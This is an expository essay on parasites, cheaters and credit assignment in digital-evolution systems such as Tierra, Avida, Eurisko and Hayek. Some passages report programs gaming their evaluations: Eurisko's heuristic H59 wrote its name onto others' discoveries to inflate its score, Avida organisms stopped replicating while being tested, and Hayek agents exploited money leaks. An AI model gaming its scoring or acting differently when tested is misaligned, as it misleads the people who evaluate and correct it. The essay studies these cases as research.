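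The test is precise, but it considers only two strings at a time. In a ring where A copies B, B copies C and C copies A, each member would count as a parasite of the one that copies it, even though each also helps keep the ring going by copying another. A count of parasitic reactions may therefore include some strings that indirectly help their hosts.

Spatial structure allowed the replicators to survive in the other eight runs. They spread into empty cells in waves, and parasites multiplied at the rear of each wave. The replicators also evolved defences, which Hickinbotham and colleagues traced in detail in one run. The first was a "self-scan", in which a replicator overwrites itself with its own code before it copies its partner. This wastes time, but it delays the copying of parasites as well. A replicator of 80 symbols that scans itself first needs 160 steps to copy another replicator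 and 125 to copy a parasite of 45 symbols, so the parasite's speed advantage falls from 78 per cent to 28 per cent.

Later replicators passed execution to the partner and copied only if the partner's code passed it back, which short parasites could not do because they lacked the necessary instruction. New parasites with that instruction soon appeared, and the replicators evolved further checks, until only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. Simpler replicators then spread, and parasites returned. This sequence matches Koonin and colleagues' prediction that defences decay when parasites are rare, though the detailed evidence comes from a single run.

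New parasites nearly always descended from replicators that had lost the ability to copy themselves, not from older parasites. They inherited the replicators' latest checks and could pass them. Wiping out one line of parasites gave no lasting protection, because the replicators could produce another.

### Replicators that arose from random programs

Ray and the Stringmol team both began with a hand-written replicator, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each in BFF, a version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In each round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program and split it in two again. BFF programs can copy bytes, but the system did not reward them for doing so. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, replicators took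 over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

Replicators did not arise in every language the team tried. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, and the shortest replicator they could write in it took 60 bytes. None appeared even after billions of executions, so there were no hosts for parasites to exploit. A hand-written replicator did spread quickly once the team added it.

The team detected takeovers in BFF by measuring how well the soup compressed, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. They also attached a unique tag to every original byte and watched a few tags displace the rest. Both methods reveal widespread copying, but neither distinguishes an independent replicator from a program that a neighbour's code has copied. The paper mentions parasites only when it describes Tierra, so it provides no evidence either way about parasites in its own soups.

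BFF's rules seem to leave room for parasites. Execution starts at the beginning of the joined pair and skips any byte that is not an instruction. If the first program contains no instructions, execution continues into the second, whose copying loop could then write the first program over the second, making the first a parasite. But losing its copying code would save the parasite no time, because its tape would still be 64 bytes long.

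A later test by the same Google group is closer to what a search for parasites would need. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) run a *BFF* program next to random bytes, then run the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and continue for five generations. They count the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive across separate trials. A parasite would normally fail this test because random bytes rarely contain working copying code. To find parasites, one could run each failed program next to a known replicator and see which ones the replicator copies.

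The test also led the group to revise its account of how replicators arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had concluded that they came mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other. Knierim and colleagues found that a BFF soup went through about five million programs before the first replicator appeared. Random sampling took 29 million programs when all byte values were equally likely, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. With a suitable mix of instructions, random sampling produces replicators faster than interaction does, although they still need interaction to spread.

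### Private memory, compartments and fixed costs

Each premise of the argument has exceptions. Avida, for example, by default prevents programs from executing each other's code, which parasites need to do to reproduce. A program that loses its copying routine therefore leaves no offspring, however short it is.

Compartments allow sharing but confine it to small groups. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* describes a simulation of primitive cells, each containing several kinds of gene that contribute to its metabolism. Parasitic genes contribute nothing and copy faster, so they spread within a cell but slow its growth. When a cell divides, chance gives some daughters fewer parasites than others, and those daughters grow and divide sooner. Parasites started as a quarter of all gene copies, with a 50 per cent copying advantage. Their share began to fall in the second generation,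 and they had practically disappeared after about 16 generations.

Shorter programs don't replicate faster if copying takes the same time at any length. The experiment in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. Replicators that needed only a few bytes for these instructions later replaced them, but still copied all 32 bytes. The later replicators won because they tolerated mutation better and had room for code that solved mathematical tasks, which earned them more interactions.

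Adding the same delay to every copy can also keep parasites out without entirely removing their advantage. In the earlier model where hosts copy themselves, if each copy takes extra time equal to copying 40 instructions, a host needs 120 units of time instead of 80, and a parasite needs 85 instead of 45. Hosts alone then fill 70 per cent of the space instead of 80, and the parasite just fails to invade. Where hosts depend on one another for copying, the same delay would wipe them out even without parasites, because they could no longer replace their losses. A shorter delay would only postpone the collapse.

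### What "inevitable" depends on

"Inevitable" can mean that parasites will arise or that they will persist. For them to arise, there must be copying errors, mutation must be able to produce a parasite, and there must be enough births. If each birth has a chance u of producing a parasite, the chance of having none after n births is (1 − u)ⁿ. In Tierra, u was roughly 1 in 10,000 for the mutation that led to the parasite 0045aaa. The chance that this mutation has not occurred is 37 per cent after 10,000 births and about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. If u is zero, as it would be for a language model that copies its weights exactly, parasites can only come from outside the population.

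A parasite that arises may still fail to spread, because a new type begins as a single copy, which chance can easily destroy. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one working replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. Repeated mutation gives parasites many chances to start spreading, but they still need access to copying machinery and an advantage large enough to make up for the times when they find no host.

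Whether a defence lasts also depends on where it is implemented. The argument that defences decay applies to those that replicators carry in their own heritable material, such as the checks in Stringmol, because mutation can remove them and selection favours replicators that avoid the extra work. Avida's memory protection is exempt because it is part of the simulator, which mutations in a program cannot change.

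## How parasites changed the evolution of their hosts in Avida

Avida's memory protection blocks Tierra-style parasites, so researchers have to add parasites to study them there. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) did this in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* to find out how parasites affect their hosts' evolution.

### Processors, memory and logic tasks

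Each Avida organism is a circular list of instructions with its own virtual processor and memory. To reproduce, it copies its instructions one at a time and then divides. Avida measures time in updates, and each organism executes an average of 30 instructions per update.

Organisms can also read numbers, process them and output the results. Avida compares the outputs with a list of logic functions, which work on binary digits. The only logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs have a 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build the other functions out of NANDs. Applying NAND to a number and itself gives NOT, for example, and NAND followed by NOT gives AND. The smallest number of NANDs that a function needs is the usual measure of its complexity:

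| Functions | NANDs needed |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 |
| AND, ORN | 2 |
| OR, ANDN | 3 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 |
| EQU | 5 |

EQU gives 1 wherever its two inputs agree. The shortest program for it needs nearly 20 instructions that work together exactly.

Avida experiments commonly reward these tasks with extra processor time. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2003 experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues in which the reward rose with a task's complexity and EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the parasite experiments of 2011 and 2014, a host that performed any of the nine tasks instead received a share of the same resource, which it needed to reproduce. A host therefore had to perform at least one task but gained nothing extra from a harder one.

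### The parasites that Zaman and colleagues added

The added parasites are programs that run inside a host as a second thread, a separate line of execution on the same processor. After a parasite copies itself, it injects the copy into a randomly chosen cell of the world. The copy fails if the cell is empty or the organism there already has a parasite. Otherwise, it infects the organism only if the two perform at least one task in common.

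Zaman and colleagues compare this to viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli*. The viruses attach to surface receptors that the bacterium uses to take in food, so it cannot simply discard them. An Avida host likewise has to perform some task to reproduce, and any parasite that performs one of the same tasks can infect it, so the host can escape only by changing tasks.

In the main experiments, a parasite took 80 per cent of its host's processor time. The first host needed 63 updates to reproduce when uninfected. With only a fifth of its processor time, it would need about 315, and another organism's offspring could easily overwrite it before then. When the team set the parasite's share to 100 per cent, infection killed the host, and the host and parasite populations rose and fell in Lotka–Volterra cycles. At 50 per cent, both populations settled at steady levels.

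The team also barred hosts from creating extra threads, because extra threads could have made them resistant. This precaution is sensible in Avida, where organisms in another experiment evolved to stop replicating while being tested. A host that managed to divide lost its infection, so parasites could spread only by infecting other hosts, not by passing from a host to its offspring.

Installed parasites like these provide no evidence about whether parasitism arises by itself, because the experimenters wrote the first parasite and decided how infection works and how much a parasite steals. That evidence has to come from systems such as Tierra and Stringmol, where mutation produced the parasites. Installed parasites are much better for measuring effects, because an experimenter can run the same hosts many times with and without them. This is difficult when hosts keep producing parasites by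 mutation. For his diversity experiment, Ray had to switch mutation off and add 0045aaa, a parasite that had originally arisen by mutation, to one of the two communities himself. In Avida, only the first parasites were installed. They could perform only NOT, and their descendants evolved any other abilities they had.

### More kinds of host

The 2011 study compared 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each over 200,000 updates. Zaman and colleagues classified hosts by which of the nine tasks they performed, which allows 2⁹ = 512 types, and measured diversity with the Shannon index:

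H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of hosts that belong to type i. H is zero if all hosts are of one type and ln n if n types are equally common. Parasites raised H by 1.784, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.506 to 2.063. That is the same increase as multiplying the number of equally common types by about six. The comparison leaves out nine of the 50 communities because their parasites died out in at least one version of the run.

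The team then repeated the runs with mutation switched off for the second half. The gap in diversity between populations with and without parasites was still 1.15, so the parasites maintained much of the extra diversity without a supply of new mutants. This happened because of the rule of infection. When one type of host becomes common, parasites that match it spread and hold it back, while rare types that perform other tasks escape.

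The size of the effect also depends on the environment. All nine tasks drew on a single resource, so without parasites, selection did little to make hosts differ from one another.

### More complex hosts

Diversity could increase without any host becoming more complex, so the 2014 study looked at complexity directly. Zaman and colleagues started every population with hosts that performed only NOT, ran it for 500,000 updates and recorded the NANDs needed for each host's hardest task. They varied what the parasites could do:

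| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|
| None | Low; EQU evolved in 0 of 50 populations |
| Coevolving with the hosts | Highest; EQU evolved in 17 of 50 |
| Coevolving, then removed halfway | Between the first two |
| Frozen: a fixed mix of types taken from the midpoint of a coevolution run | Between the first two |
| Replayed: a changing mix recorded in an earlier run | Between the first two |
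| One mutant at a time, with no populations | No detectable difference from hosts without parasites |

Complexity rose a little even without parasites. The hosts began with the minimum complexity needed to reproduce, so random change could only increase it. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers between a pub wall and the kerb and must eventually reach the kerb.

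The much larger rise with parasites needs another explanation. Harder tasks do not protect hosts better in Avida, as they would in a simple arms race, because a parasite that performs EQU enters an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite enters a NOT host. Hosts could in principle have escaped by switching from NOT to NAND and later back again, without becoming more complex. The first new task to evolve was usually NAND.

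Zaman and colleagues argue that parasites kept hosts from returning to simpler tasks because the parasites retained their old tasks while gaining new ones. They call this accumulated range of tasks a "memory" of past hosts. Individual parasites often performed four or five tasks, since each extra task gave them access to more hosts, while most hosts performed only one, since each extra task exposed them to more parasites. If the parasites together cover the four simplest tasks, a host can escape them only by performing a task of complexity 3 or more.

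The one-mutant-at-a-time experiment tests the idea. The team picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. A parasite had to infect only the latest host, so it gained nothing by keeping older tasks, and the hosts remained simple. This design also removes competition within each population, so the result can't be attributed to the parasites' range alone. The coevolving populations provide more direct support, because the tasks that shut out the largest share of the parasites present became more complex over time.

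A later experiment in another system fits this account. In *Saved by the Symbiont* (Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues, 2026), parasites also had to match their host's task, but each organism could perform only one kind of task in its lifetime, so no parasite could become a generalist. Parasites still promoted complex tasks, but hosts often switched back to simple ones. The experiment differed from Avida in other ways too; for instance, its parasites made hosts more likely to die during periodic episodes of stress.

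### Why a fixed set of parasites had less effect

The frozen treatment separates the effect of coevolution from the effect of exposure to parasites alone. Its parasites were diverse and already performed a range of tasks, but their mix never changed, because each newborn parasite received a type drawn at random from the saved list. Hosts in this treatment became more complex than hosts without parasites but less complex than hosts that coevolved with them. A host that found a task few of the frozen parasites performed could keep it, because no more parasites would evolve to perform it.

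The replayed parasites changed as they had in an earlier run, regardless of what the hosts in the new run did. These hosts did not match the coevolved ones, as they should have if a changing environment were enough. This result is harder to interpret than the frozen one because hosts drove the replayed parasites to extinction in 30 populations, compared with only three of 49 in the frozen treatment. Many populations in the replay treatment therefore spent part of the run without parasites.

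The team also started populations with hosts and parasites that performed EQU, the hardest task. At first, hosts escaped the parasites by evolving to perform simpler tasks. Their complexity fell quickly, then levelled off well above that of hosts without parasites, at about the level reached by populations that started from NOT. This answers the objection that hosts became complex only because they had started with a simple task. It also indicates that the parasites maintained a certain level of complexity rather than pushing it up without limit, although the experiment could not have shown an unlimited rise with only nine tasks available.

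Complex traits can evolve without parasites. Lenski's graded rewards produced EQU in slightly more populations than parasites did, although the set-ups differed. *Gene duplications potentiate adaptive evolution of complex traits* (Zaman, 2026) reports that Avida organisms also evolved complex functions faster when mutations could duplicate stretches of their code.

### Hosts that could change faster

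Parasites also changed the effects that mutations could have on their hosts. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population and tested every possible change to a single instruction. Mutations that replaced one task with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had coevolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. Complex tasks might have been easier to switch from, so the team also compared pairs of hosts that performed identical tasks. The coevolved hosts still had significantly more task-switching mutations.

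A host that can switch tasks in one mutation escapes its parasites immediately, while a host that has to gain the new task before it loses the old one is exposed for a time to the parasites of both. When parasites keep spreading to whatever task is common, the lineages that survive are mostly those whose offspring switch easily. Biologists call this second-order selection, and it happens even though selection cannot favour a mutation for the effects of later ones.

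Parasites also changed the hosts' family trees. In runs without parasites, the last common ancestor of the hosts alive at the end typically lived about 70 per cent of the way through the run, because successful types had repeatedly replaced the rest. In runs with parasites, that ancestor typically lived 3 per cent of the way through, so separate lineages had coexisted almost from the start.

### When parasites reduce diversity

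These experiments provided one resource, in a world without local neighbourhoods. In *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, Acosta and Zaman (2022) compared parasites with a wider range of resources as sources of diversity. They divided a constant total supply into 1, 4, 10 or 20 resources, each of which hosts could obtain by performing different tasks. They ran ten populations for each combination of conditions, with and without parasites.

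With one resource, parasites again increased host diversity. With four, parasites made no difference, and hosts with or without them were about as diverse as hosts with parasites and one resource. With ten or twenty, populations with parasites were less diverse than those without.

Competition may explain the reversal. When there are many resources, hosts that use a neglected one do well, and this divides the population into specialists. Parasites reduce the number of hosts, so resources go unused and there is less to gain from specialising. Acosta and Zaman found unused resources building up where parasites were present. Their evidence for the reversal is thin, though, because they excluded populations whose parasites had died out. This left five of ten populations in the runs with ten resources and three of ten in the runs with twenty.

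Experiments with bacteria gave similar results. Acosta and Zaman cite a 2002 study by Buckling and Rainey in which viruses prevented *Pseudomonas fluorescens* from diversifying into the niches available to it. Diversity was measured by the appearance of the colonies, which may have missed other differences. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Brockhurst and colleagues, which found that parasites can suppress diversity in structured populations, where hosts do not all mix freely, by weakening competition between hosts.

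Acosta and Zaman measured complexity by ranking tasks by how rarely they evolved. Unlike diversity, complexity was higher in hosts with parasites at every number of resources. Parasites can therefore make hosts more complex and less varied at the same time.

### When a costly defence pays

Koonin and colleagues argued that defences decay once parasites are gone. A successful defence can therefore remove the selection that maintains it. *Complexity as an evolutionary response to parasites* (Tuccio, Seoane and Solé, 2026) analyses this feedback mathematically, for hosts that can acquire extra machinery that protects them but slows their replication. Parasites select for this machinery only when their efficiency exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, more efficient parasites only reduce the number of hosts. Above it, they make hosts more complex, while the numbers of hosts and parasites stay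 nearly constant.

A small model, simpler than a full treatment and meant only as an illustration, has the same features. Let x be the simple hosts, z the complex hosts and y the parasites, with s = 1 − x − z as the free space:

x′ = x(s − y)

z′ = z(s − c − (1 − p)y)

y′ = y(k(x + (1 − p)z) − 1)

Complex hosts' defence lowers their growth rate by c and prevents a fraction p of the harm from parasites, whose efficiency is k. At a steady state with both kinds of host, the two must grow equally well, which requires the abundance of parasites, y, to equal c/p. If parasites were more common than this, complex hosts would spread because their defence would prevent more harm than it causes, and if parasites were rarer, simple hosts would spread.

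Suppose c = 0.1 and p = 0.5. As k rises from 1 to 1.25, all hosts are simple, and they fall from 100 to 80 per cent of the space. Above 1.25, complex hosts begin to replace simple ones, while the total for hosts stays at 80 per cent and parasites stay at 0.2. Three quarters of the hosts are complex at k = 2, and all of them are at k = 2.5.

Tuccio and colleagues also found that above the threshold, how complexity responds depends on how much protection the machinery gives, not on its cost. In the small model z = (1 − c/p − 1/k)/p, so the cost helps set the threshold, but the rate at which z rises with k depends only on p and k. Surprisingly, they found that fairly weak defences can sustain the most complexity. If the defence above blocked 80 per cent of the harm instead of half, for the same cost, only 54 per cent of hosts would carry it at k = 2, because fewer protected hosts would be enough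 to keep parasites down to the level at which the defence's benefit equals its cost.

In the model by Tuccio and colleagues, when several levels of complexity are possible, hosts first become more diverse as pressure from parasites grows, and then converge on the highest level. Strong pressure from parasites can thus reduce diversity even without the competition for resources that Acosta and Zaman describe. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) presents an earlier model in which hosts and parasites are strings of bits. Hosts in that model became more complex to escape parasites, even though complexity was otherwise a disadvantage, but some arms races ended in ecological collapse.

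The Avida results do not test the threshold. The comparisons of hosts with and without parasites all used severe parasites, which took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Repeating the comparisons with parasites that take 10 or 20 per cent would show whether mild parasites also make hosts more complex. The protection that a task gives in Avida also changes as parasites evolve to perform the task, whereas p is fixed in the small model.

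### Test cases as parasites

Engineers used this kind of coevolution before Avida existed. *Reciprocally induced coevolution* (2012) credits Danny Hillis with introducing host–parasite coevolution to computer science. In 1990, he published an experiment on evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are out of order. He aimed to sort any 16 numbers in as few comparisons as possible.

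The difficulty is testing the candidates. A network that sorts every sequence of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers, but there are 65,536 such sequences. If the experimenter uses a small fixed sample, networks can evolve that sort the sample and fail on other inputs. For example, suppose a network for three numbers compares the first and second numbers and then the second and third. It sorts four of the six possible orders but fails on 2, 3, 1 and on 3, 2, 1, so it would get a perfect score on a test set without those two orders.

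Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Networks scored by sorting the test cases they met, and sets of test cases scored when networks failed to sort them. Once most networks could sort a case, it scored little and harder cases replaced it. The best network evolved this way used 61 comparisons, compared with 65 when the tests did not evolve. The best design known at the time, found by a person, used 60.

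Hillis called the test cases parasites, but they did not use the networks' code or energy to reproduce. His program copied the test cases and the networks according to explicit scores. The test cases did evolve in response to their opponents' current abilities, as Avida's parasites did except when they were frozen.

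## Cheating on cooperation and on shared reward

Cheaters appeared in Tierra much later than parasites because a cheater needs others that already cooperate, whereas a parasite needs only a host it can use.

### The cheater 0027aab

After hyperparasites such as 0080gai had wiped out the parasites, the remaining programs were nearly alike. Ray found that some of their descendants could reproduce only next to their own kind. One of these social programs, 0061acg, has 61 instructions, 24 per cent fewer than the ancestor.

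After each copy, 0061acg has to return to the code at its beginning that measures its address and length. To get there, it searches for a pattern that programs of its kind carry at their end. If a similar program lies directly before it in memory, execution jumps to that neighbour's last instructions and then continues into the beginning of 0061acg. Without such a neighbour, 0061acg cannot reproduce.

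Ray thought this arrangement spread because it let programs be shorter. In the ancestor, 48 of the 80 instructions are pattern digits, in twelve groups of four. The social programs use groups of three, which saves one instruction per group but leaves only eight possible patterns instead of sixteen. By catching each other's jumps, they can use some patterns for two purposes.

The arrangement also sends each program's pointer across the boundary between two neighbours. The program 0027aab, only 27 instructions long, reproduces by sitting at that boundary:

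1. A social program finishes a copy and jumps to the end of the neighbour before it.
2. The pointer runs off the end of that neighbour and enters 0027aab.
3. The code of 0027aab puts its own address and length into the processor's registers.
4. It then sends the pointer on to the social program, but past the measuring code that would have replaced those values.
5. The social program's processor copies 0027aab.

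This method could not have worked on the ancestor, because the ancestor's pointer returns to places inside its own code and does not cross such a boundary.

Ray calls 0027aab both a cheater and a "hyper-hyper-parasite". It is a parasite because it reproduces using a neighbour's processor and copying code and gives nothing back. It also harms the neighbour directly by taking processor time that would otherwise have gone into copying the neighbour.

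The parasite 0027aab is also a cheater only if catching a neighbour's jump is cooperation in the strict sense, which requires that the trait evolved partly because it helped others. Ray attributes the evolution of social programs to the high relatedness in these populations, but relatedness could have mattered in two ways. A program that helps a near-identical neighbour helps to spread its own code, which is a standard reason for cooperation to evolve. If that is why catching jumps evolved, 0027aab is a cheater. Alternatively, relatedness may just have made the mechanism work, because a jump succeeds only if the neighbour's end carries the right pattern. In that case 0027aab is a parasite but not a cheater.

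### How organisms in Avida chose whom to help

Biologists express the effect of relatedness with Hamilton's rule. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* gives it as

rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r their relatedness. Roughly, r measures how much likelier the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the gene for helping. Some biologists have recently proposed replacing inclusive fitness, the theory behind the rule. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that its supposed failures rest on misunderstandings.

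The theory predicts that selection will favour genes that direct help more accurately towards copies of themselves. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, tested this in Avida. They added instructions that let an organism donate energy to one of its eight neighbours, each choosing the recipient by a different rule. The donor lost 5 units per donation and the recipient gained 50, so by Hamilton's rule selection should favour donating whenever relatedness (r) is above 0.1. The team capped donations at 100 per organism.

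Every experiment had 50 runs, each starting with 3,600 identical organisms that made no donations. Mutation then inserted the donation instructions. The team judged each rule by comparing how often organisms in the final populations used it with how often they used an instruction that did nothing.

| Who receives the donation | Result |
|---|---|
| Any neighbour | Selection acted against it |
| A parent or offspring | Rose almost to 100 donations per organism |
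| A neighbour whose code is more than 85 per cent the same | About 90 donations; donations to kin fell below 10 |
| A neighbour that has donated this way at least once | Lost to the similarity rule |
| A neighbour that has donated this way at least 100 times | Beat the kin and similarity rules |
| A neighbour that has donated this way exactly as often as the donor | Beat the kin and similarity rules |

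Indiscriminate giving failed even though offspring settled near their parents and neighbours were therefore often related. Competition for space may explain this, since a neighbour that receives help can produce offspring that overwrite the helper. Competition may also explain why benefits had to be fairly large. Parents and offspring share about half their code by descent, so by Hamilton's rule a benefit of more than twice the cost should be enough, but Clune and colleagues found that their results held when the benefit was at least about three times the cost.

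The similarity rule beat the kin rule because it was more accurate. Organisms reproduced sexually, so an offspring might not inherit its parent's instruction for helping. About 35 per cent of donations to kin went to organisms that differed from the donor by more than 15 edits in a genome of 100 instructions. Recipients differed from donors by an average of 14 edits under the kin rule and 7 under the similarity rule.

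### The bare minimum

The three rules based on past donations are versions of a "green beard". Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them help anyone else with that marker, and Dawkins suggested a green beard as the marker. The help should always go to another carrier of the gene.

One way to cheat is to display the marker without helping. An Avida organism could have done this by carrying the donation instruction in code that never ran. Clune and colleagues prevented this by testing each newborn separately and counting it as a green-beard only if it had executed the instruction at least once.

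They had not prevented organisms from giving as little as possible. Danielle Whittaker, the managing director of BEACON, an evolution research centre at Michigan State University, told The State News (2010) that the green-beards were "doing the bare minimum". Suppose every organism donates twice. Each gives up 10 units and receives 100 on average, for a gain of 90. An organism that donates only once gives up 5 and still receives 100, so it gains 95 and leaves more offspring. Once every organism donates only once, each gains 45, whereas each would have gained 4,500 if all had donated 100 times.

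To check this explanation, Clune and colleagues varied the number of donations an organism had to make before others would donate to it. With thresholds of 1, 25, 50 and 100, donations rose to about the threshold and stopped there. The original green-beard rule had lost because it left most opportunities for helping unused, and organisms used the similarity rule for those instead, but the green-beard rule won when the threshold was raised to 100.

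A fixed threshold works only if the experimenter sets it near the best level. The last rule in the table avoids this problem by matching each donor with recipients that give exactly as much. An organism that reduces its donations loses its old partners. The team compared this to beards whose colour reveals how generous the wearer is. Donations rose close to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients differed by 53 edits on average, so this rule paired organisms that the kin and similarity rules would have missed. The rule also worked when offspring landed at random places in the population.

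This success depended on the simulator making beard colour always match the number of donations, so no organism could display one level of generosity and practise another. Clune and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Jansen and van Baalen in which colour and helping could vary separately. In that model, cheaters displaced each group of altruists in turn, and altruism survived only because new groups kept forming. Clune's team thought it unlikely that a natural gene could change the marker, the level of generosity and the choice of recipients all at once.

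Even in Avida, the guarantee depends on how the simulator counts donations. If it counted only those made in a separate test, an organism could donate during the test, give nothing in the population, and still qualify for help.

The kin and similarity rules need no such guarantee. Clune and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment. A mutant that helps its relatives less does well at first, because they continue to help it. But only its closest relatives recognise it as kin, so it displaces them. Its descendants then receive help only from one another, and more distant relatives, which still help generously, outcompete them. Generosity can increase in a similar way, but a more generous mutant starts at a disadvantage and needs luck to survive the first few generations.

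Recognition can also use many traits at once. *50 shades of greenbeard* (2023) models individuals that donate only to others that are similar enough across a set of continuously varying traits. With several such traits, altruism generally persisted even without a perfect link between any one marker and helping. Selection changed the traits and the helping strategy together.

### Stolen credit in Eurisko

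The simulator in these experiments could always identify the donor. But when several programs contribute to one result, someone has to decide which of them deserve the reward, a problem computer scientists call credit assignment. A program that can influence the decision can profit from others' work.

The best-known case comes from Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built to discover concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb for guiding a search). Its heuristics could create and modify other heuristics. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), each concept and heuristic had a record with an entry called MyCreator, which named the person or heuristic that created it. The record also contained a usefulness score of up to 1,000. When several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko gave priority to those with higher scores, other things being equal.

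One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a score of 999. Lenat could not at first understand what it was doing so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes H59 as looking through new concepts for those with the highest scores and writing its name in their MyCreator entries, and concludes that it "had learned how to cheat".

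By the definitions used for digital organisms, H59 is an exploit, because it raised a score meant to measure usefulness without being useful. It gained from others' contributions, as a cheater does, but it was not strictly cheating on cooperation, because Eurisko's heuristics had not evolved to help one another. The harm to the heuristics that made the discoveries depends on how Eurisko awarded credit. If it divided a fixed amount among all the heuristics listed, they lost part of their share. If it gave each one full credit, they lost only their advantage over H59.

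Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because heuristics could alter Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not change. This stops a heuristic from rewriting the evaluation, but the rules for awarding credit still have to be sound, because a protected rule that rewarded every name on the list would still have rewarded H59.

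### Hayek, an economy of programs

Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, looked to economics for sound credit rules. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a system named Hayek, made up of many small programs, called agents, that each hold money.

Hayek's agents take turns working on a shared problem. Only the agent that currently owns the problem may act on it, and ownership changes hands by auction:

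1. Each agent simulates what it would do next and estimates how much the resulting position would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner.
3. The new owner carries out its actions and collects any reward that they earn.
4. The next auction begins, and the owner receives the winning bid.

Agents also pay a small tax on the computing they do. An agent that becomes rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it some starting money and later takes a share of its profits. Hayek removes any agent whose money falls below what it started with.

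The design satisfies three conditions: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and trades neither create nor destroy money. An owner can keep its property by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Agents that make bad trades go broke. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable trades under these conditions, a new agent can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside.

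They say that Tierra, Avida, Eurisko and classifier systems do not enforce such property rights. In classifier systems, an earlier design by the computer scientist John Holland, many simple rules are active at once and usually share the reward. Any rule can then profit by being active when a reward arrives, even if its action made the result worse.

### A freeloader among three agents

Suppose a task earns a reward of 90 units. Agent A does the first half and agent B the second, and each uses 10 units on computing. Agent F stays active throughout but does none of the work and uses no units.

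If all active agents share the reward equally, A and B receive 45 units each without F and 30 each with it. F also receives 30 but uses none of its units on the work, so it ends up with more than A or B. If successful agents are copied, freeloaders will multiply. With ten freeloaders, each share is 7.5 units, and A and B each lose 2.5 units every time they complete the task.

Now suppose Hayek's rules apply. A buys the unfinished task for 10 units, does its half and sells the task to B for 50. B finishes it and collects the 90. F can get money only by owning the task, so it outbids B and pays A 51. F does no work on the task, so B again bids 50, and F sells at a loss of 1.

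| Profit after computing costs | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, without F | 35 | 35 | – |
| Equal shares, with F | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Hayek's rules, without F | 30 | 30 | – |
| Hayek's rules, with F | 31 | 30 | −1 |

If F starts with 51 units, this one trade leaves it with less money than it started with, and Hayek removes it. If F damages A's work while it owns the task, B will bid less and F will lose more. But a better agent that could finish the task with only 5 units of computing could outbid B and still make a larger profit.

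In the same example, if the system added 5 units to every sale to encourage trade, F would buy for 51 and receive 55, making a profit of 4 without doing anything useful. Baum and Durdanovic ran versions of Hayek that did not conserve money, in various ways, and the agents learned to use every way of creating money instead of solving the problem. When too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

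They also tested a violation of property rights by choosing each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids. Under this rule, F could bid 5 against B's 50 and win one auction in eleven. It would then pay A 5 and probably sell to B for 50, gaining 45 units. A would lose 15 because it could no longer refuse a low offer.

Runs with this lottery never solved problems of more than six blocks in Blocks World, where the agents have to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. With normal auctions, Hayek solved problems of 100 blocks almost every time, and its best run solved nearly 90 per cent of those with 200 blocks. Hayek received a reward only when the whole stack was correct, often after hundreds of agents had acted in turn. Baum and Durdanovic had also given the agents a function that counted the correctly placed blocks. The lottery runs failed even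 with this function, which shows that the auction rules mattered. The function helped too, since normal auctions reached about 50 blocks without it.

Hayek's rules make harmful agents lose money, so Hayek eventually removes them, but the rules do not prevent the harm these agents do before then. New agents often caused a task to fail, which kept the average reward below what the established agents could have earned alone.

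### Whether the rules exclude useful cooperation

An agent in Hayek makes a profit only if it sells for more than it paid, so successive bids must rise on average. Baum and Durdanovic acknowledge that this excludes many programs that a person might sensibly write. A programmer would give an urgent step a high bid so that it runs first. Suppose an agent that repairs a rare fault bids 80 whenever the fault appears, and the repaired task then sells for 50. The agent does useful work but loses 30 each time, until Hayek removes it.

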